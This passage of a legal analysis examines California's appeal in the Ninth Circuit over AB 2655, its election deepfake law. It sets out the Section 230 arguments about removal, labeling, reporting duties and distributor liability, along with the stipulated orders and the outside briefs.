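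An injunction for X and Rumble would not fully protect the content creators, because the state could still use AB 2655 to make YouTube take down a Babylon Bee video. Mendez had the parties discuss how to handle the remaining constitutional claims, and California agreed not to enforce the act against any provider of an interactive computer service. The order lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples. In return, the content creators agreed that Mendez need not decide their claims "at this time".

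The stipulated order has no expiry date. It continues if the Ninth Circuit upholds the judgment and ends if the court vacates the judgment. The content creators would then lose their protection, although Mendez has not ruled against their constitutional claims. The order does not specify what happens if the court vacates only part of the judgment, for example by reviving the labeling requirement.

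While both orders were in force, the attorney general and the secretary of state could enforce almost nothing in AB 2655. In theory they could still act against a covered platform that was not an interactive computer service, but it is hard to think of one that does not give multiple users access to a server. Alliance Defending Freedom points out that California has not named any.

AB 2655 also let district attorneys, city attorneys, candidates and local elections officials sue, and they could still try to, because neither order names them. If a candidate sued Facebook over a fake video, Facebook would have to raise Section 230 in its defence. It could cite Mendez's ruling, but a California state judge would not have to follow it.

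## How strong is California's case on appeal?

California filed its notice of appeal on 19 September 2025 and its opening brief in January 2026. The plaintiffs' answers were first due on 11 February, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. The plaintiffs filed their answers on 11 March, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs a week later. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

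The main dispute is whether AB 2655 treats the platforms as publishers. The appeal judges will decide that question without deferring to Mendez, but a three-judge panel has to follow the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, which make the removal requirement very hard to save. California has a better chance with the labeling and reporting requirements, and it also has an argument about distributors that the Ninth Circuit has never settled.

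The quotations from California's opening brief below come from its opponents' briefs, which naturally pick out the passages they want to attack.

### Is a platform a publisher if it has no choice?

California first argues that Section 230 protects the choices a service makes as a publisher about what to carry, and that platforms have "no editorial discretion" over material covered by AB 2655. Once someone reports a qualifying deepfake, the platform has to remove or label it, whatever it thinks of the post. On this view, when the state acts against a platform that refuses, it is enforcing a legal obligation rather than overriding an editorial decision.

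Alliance Defending Freedom replies that having no choice and making one's own choice are "two sides of the same coin". *Barnes v. Yahoo!* supports this reply. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred Cecilia Barnes's negligence claim, even though a win for her would also have left Yahoo no choice about removing the fake profiles of her.

X Corp. adds that California's argument would apply to almost any removal law. A state could order platforms to delete "excessively violent" posts, define the term, and then say that platforms had no discretion left for Section 230 to protect. That would defeat much of Section 230's purpose.

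X also says that California is wrong about the facts, since reviewers would still have to judge whether a post was deceptive, harmful or satirical. X is right, but its argument doesn't depend on this, because even a law covering only fakes that software could identify perfectly would dictate what platforms publish.

### Does acting on a report count as monitoring?

California's second argument relies on the word "monitor" in the *Calise* test. California says AB 2655 does not make platforms "continuously watch for, proactively review for, or affirmatively search for" deepfakes, because they can wait for a report.

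*HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019) is probably the best precedent for this argument. Santa Monica barred home-rental websites from processing bookings for unlicensed properties. The websites said they would have to take down listings to comply. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ordinance because the websites only had to check each booking against the city's registry and could leave every listing up. It also rejected the argument that Section 230 applies whenever a law might lead a company to monitor or remove content. California says Mendez made a similar mistake by holding that Section 230 preempts AB 2655 simply because the law involves other people's posts.

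But the removal requirement fails a test from *HomeAway*. The court asked whether a company could meet its duty "without changes to content posted by the website's users". A rental website could do so by declining a booking, while a platform can't remove a deepfake without removing what a user posted.

*Doe 1 v. Twitter*, which the Ninth Circuit decided four days before Mendez ruled, is worse for California. Two boys sued over an explicit video of them on Twitter. One had reported it, and Twitter at first left it up. The court held that Section 230 barred the claims that Twitter could have avoided only by removing posts. It allowed a claim that Twitter had failed to report the video promptly to a national child protection centre. As X Corp. quotes the decision, that duty did not require Twitter to monitor content or take "any action associated with publication (e.g., removal)" once it learned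 of the video. The court therefore treated removing a post as publishing, even when the platform had been notified of the post and did not need to search for it.

The plaintiffs also argue that AB 2655 does require monitoring. X Corp. counts the reporting system as monitoring, but this argument is weak because a company that reads its complaints is not searching its website. The duty to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify and remove copies of a deleted deepfake is a better example of required monitoring.

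California can argue that this duty began only when the platform learned of a copy. But a platform would hardly need state-of-the-art techniques to identify a copy it already knew about, so the plaintiffs' reading fits the wording better. X Corp. also points out that the act did not define "substantially similar", which would leave platforms to decide how closely a shortened or re-edited video had to match the original. Even if the judges accept California's reading of this part of the act, the removal requirement would still conflict with *Doe 1*.

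### Does it matter that the duty comes from a statute?

California's third argument is that AB 2655 itself creates an obligation for all platforms, "common-law distributors and publishers alike", in the words of MLex's *California asks US appeals court to allow election communications law* (2026), a summary of the state's brief. On this view, a platform that breaks the act is liable for disobeying a general law, so the court need not treat it as a publisher.

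The Ninth Circuit has already applied Section 230 to statutory claims. In *Calise*, it looked at what California's Unfair Competition Law required Meta to do, and barred the claim because the duty was not to advertise illegal conduct. The same approach would defeat a removal duty in AB 2655.

California relies on *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit allowed sex-trafficking victims to sue Salesforce, which had sold business software to Backpage, a classified advertising site that traffickers used. The statute in that case required Salesforce not to benefit knowingly from a trafficking venture. Salesforce could have complied by refusing to sell to Backpage, without reviewing or deleting anyone's posts. AB 2655 gave X and Rumble no comparable way to comply.

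In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2024), a federal district court in Texas rejected an argument very like California's. Texas had required platforms to filter certain content from children's accounts, and argued that liability depended on compliance with the law, not on the content. The judge replied that, by this reasoning, a state could pass a law telling social media sites to remove defamatory posts. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow that decision, but the objection applies equally to AB 2655.

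AB 2655 is also less general than California suggests, because it put these duties only on large online platforms. Minnesota's deepfake law, which X Corp. has challenged partly under Section 230, covers any person who spreads certain election deepfakes knowingly or recklessly. Minnesota can therefore argue more plausibly that its law is a general rule, but it would still have to explain why punishing a platform for leaving up a user's post does not treat it as a publisher.

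California also warns that losing could endanger other laws that require platforms to remove content. It cites its own laws on child sexual abuse material and advertising for unlicensed hemp products, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without the subject's consent. The federal law is easy to distinguish, since Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, its own statute. X Corp. also calls the Act a criminal statute, which would exempt it from Section 230, but this is only partly right because the Federal Trade Commission enforces the takedown duty through civil proceedings.

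The state laws are a harder problem for the plaintiffs. X Corp. says they are not at issue and do not regulate political speech. But Section 230(c)(1) does not distinguish political posts from other posts, so X Corp.'s argument could threaten those laws too. Alliance Defending Freedom replies that the Ninth Circuit has allowed some claims over child abuse material and fraudulent advertisements. Those claims survived because they did not depend on a duty to remove posts, so they offer little reassurance to a state that wants to order removal. The risk to those laws may lead the judges to word a ruling cautiously, but Congress would have to create the exception that California wants.

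### Does Section 230 protect distributors?

California's more promising version of this argument compares platforms to bookshops, which older liability law treated as distributors. Section 230(c)(1) mentions a "publisher or speaker" but not a distributor. Because AB 2655 required knowledge or reckless disregard, California says the law regulated platforms as distributors, much as a state may forbid a bookshop from knowingly selling child sexual abuse material.

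Justice Clarence Thomas argued for this reading of Section 230 in 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*. He noted that the law containing Section 230 also made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it. He argued that it would be odd for Congress to implicitly abolish distributor liability in an act that expressly imposed it. But he was writing only for himself, and the Court has not adopted his view.

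Other courts have mostly followed *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to America Online and later sued it for responding too slowly. The Fourth Circuit held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects both. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make services liable, they would have to investigate every complaint quickly and would have good reason to remove whatever people complained about. The plaintiffs' main practical objection to AB 2655 is the same.

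X Corp. says that most federal appeals courts agree with *Zeran*, but it cites only four of the thirteen. The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether the protection extends to distributors. In a footnote to *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), it observed only that most courts to consider the question had said it does.

X also responds that AB 2655 went beyond distributor liability because it covered "reckless disregard" as well as knowledge. This response is effective against California's description of the law, which emphasizes knowing distribution. It is weaker against the older rule, under which a distributor could be liable if it merely had "reason to know", because recklessness is harder to prove. In defamation law, recklessness generally means that a publisher had serious doubts about whether a statement was true and published it anyway.

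The phrase still matters to a platform. Suppose a candidate reports a video to X and says she never spoke the words in it. X can't verify her claim in time, and its reviewer has real doubts that the recording is authentic. X doesn't know that the video is fake, but leaving it up might count as reckless. If the act had required actual knowledge, X could have kept the post up more safely while it investigated.

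Both sides' arguments about the bookshop comparison have weaknesses. X says that laws against selling obscene material to children concern content that a court has already found unlawful, but a state can prosecute a shop over a book that no court has considered. X is right that Section 230 protects online services but not bookshops, so a state's power over a shop does not show that it has the same power over a website. California's other comparison, to a law against newspapers knowingly advertising illegal goods, hurts its case because a newspaper is a publisher.

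The distributor question is formally open, but *Barnes* and *Doe 1* leave a Ninth Circuit panel little room to decide it in California's favor. In both cases, someone told the platform about the content and asked it to act, which is how a distributor would gain knowledge, and the court still barred claims over the failure to remove the content. California could ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges or the Supreme Court to reconsider, and this is the argument most worth raising there.

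### Could the labels or the reporting tool survive?

The labeling requirement is easier for California to defend, because a platform could obey it without taking anything down. In *Doe v. Internet Brands*, the failure-to-warn case, the company ran Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, and allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find women and lure them to fake auditions. The Ninth Circuit said that the company could have warned users by posting a notice on its website. California can argue that a label on a deepfake is also a warning and leaves the user's video unchanged.

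In *Internet Brands*, however, the company had learned about the two men from outside the site, and the danger did not come from anything they had posted there. It could have given one general warning without reviewing any posts. AB 2655, by contrast, required a platform to examine a particular video and label it based on its content. The court in *Internet Brands* also said that the duty to warn did not "otherwise affect how it publishes" user content, and a mandatory label probably does. The plaintiffs have the better argument, but the precedents are less direct on labels than on removal.

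California's best chance may be the reporting requirement. In *Doe 1*, the Ninth Circuit also allowed a claim that Twitter had made it too difficult to report child sexual abuse material, because Twitter could improve its reporting system without changing what it published. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Mendez's view that AB 2655's reporting duty treated platforms as publishers. He could still be right that the duty had no purpose apart from removal and labeling. But if the judges consider the requirements for a reporting form and a 36-hour reply on their own, *Doe 1* favors California.

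Mendez's second reason for rejecting the reporting requirement was Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects tools that restrict access to content. California replies that a report does not let a user restrict anything, because AB 2655 itself determines what happens to the post. X Corp. argues that if platforms must remove every qualifying post that someone reports, then reporting is a way to restrict access.

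That is a clever answer, but someone who files a complaint has much less control than someone who sets a filter. The parties also discuss *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes*, a Ninth Circuit case that, like *Zango*, involved security software that blocked another company's programs. Neither case concerned a law that punished a company for failing to offer a tool.

The provision's purpose does not help the plaintiffs much either, because an order to provide a reporting form does not discourage a platform from building one. Mendez's reading could protect a platform that deliberately made its form hard to use. That would conflict with the result in *Doe 1*, although that decision concerned Section 230(c)(1). The Ninth Circuit could avoid the problem by holding that the reporting requirement cannot be enforced if the other two cannot.

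### What do the outside briefs add?

At least five outside briefs support the plaintiffs. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, emphasizes that notice-and-takedown systems lead platforms to remove too much, and that malicious deepfakes are hard to separate from satire and other protected speech. That supports *Zeran*'s reasoning about why Congress would have wanted to protect distributors too, but it is less relevant to whether the words "publisher or speaker" include them.

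The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also filed a brief, as did the free speech group FIRE and the technology policy group TechFreedom. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the First Amendment Coalition filed another. The Liberty Justice Center, a libertarian law firm, urged the judges to reject what it calls mandated censorship. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), which works on election law, supported California in the district court, but California does not seem to have attracted similar support on appeal.

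### Could the plaintiffs win on free speech instead?

An appeals court can uphold a judgment for a reason the trial judge did not use, if the record supports it. Alliance Defending Freedom asks the Ninth Circuit to do this under the First Amendment and the California Constitution, and X Corp. joins the request in a footnote. The judges would have ample material to rule on these grounds, because both sides submitted expert evidence and California has conceded that strict scrutiny applies.

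If the judges agree with Mendez about Section 230, they will probably stop there, since courts generally avoid constitutional questions they don't need to answer. The free speech claims would matter more if California won on some or all of its Section 230 arguments. The Ninth Circuit could then decide those claims itself or send them back to Mendez.

The Ninth Circuit has a good reason to send the First Amendment claims back to Judge Mendez. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court returned two challenges to state social media laws because the lower courts had not examined the full range of the laws' applications. AB 2655 covered search engines and advertising networks as well as sites like X, and Mendez has made no findings about how it would affect their speech. The Ninth Circuit could avoid some of that work by ruling only on how the act applied to X and Rumble.

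If the appeals court sent the case back, California would get another chance to defend AB 2655, but it would have to do so before Judge Mendez, who struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. California would have to persuade him that AB 2655 was different enough to survive.
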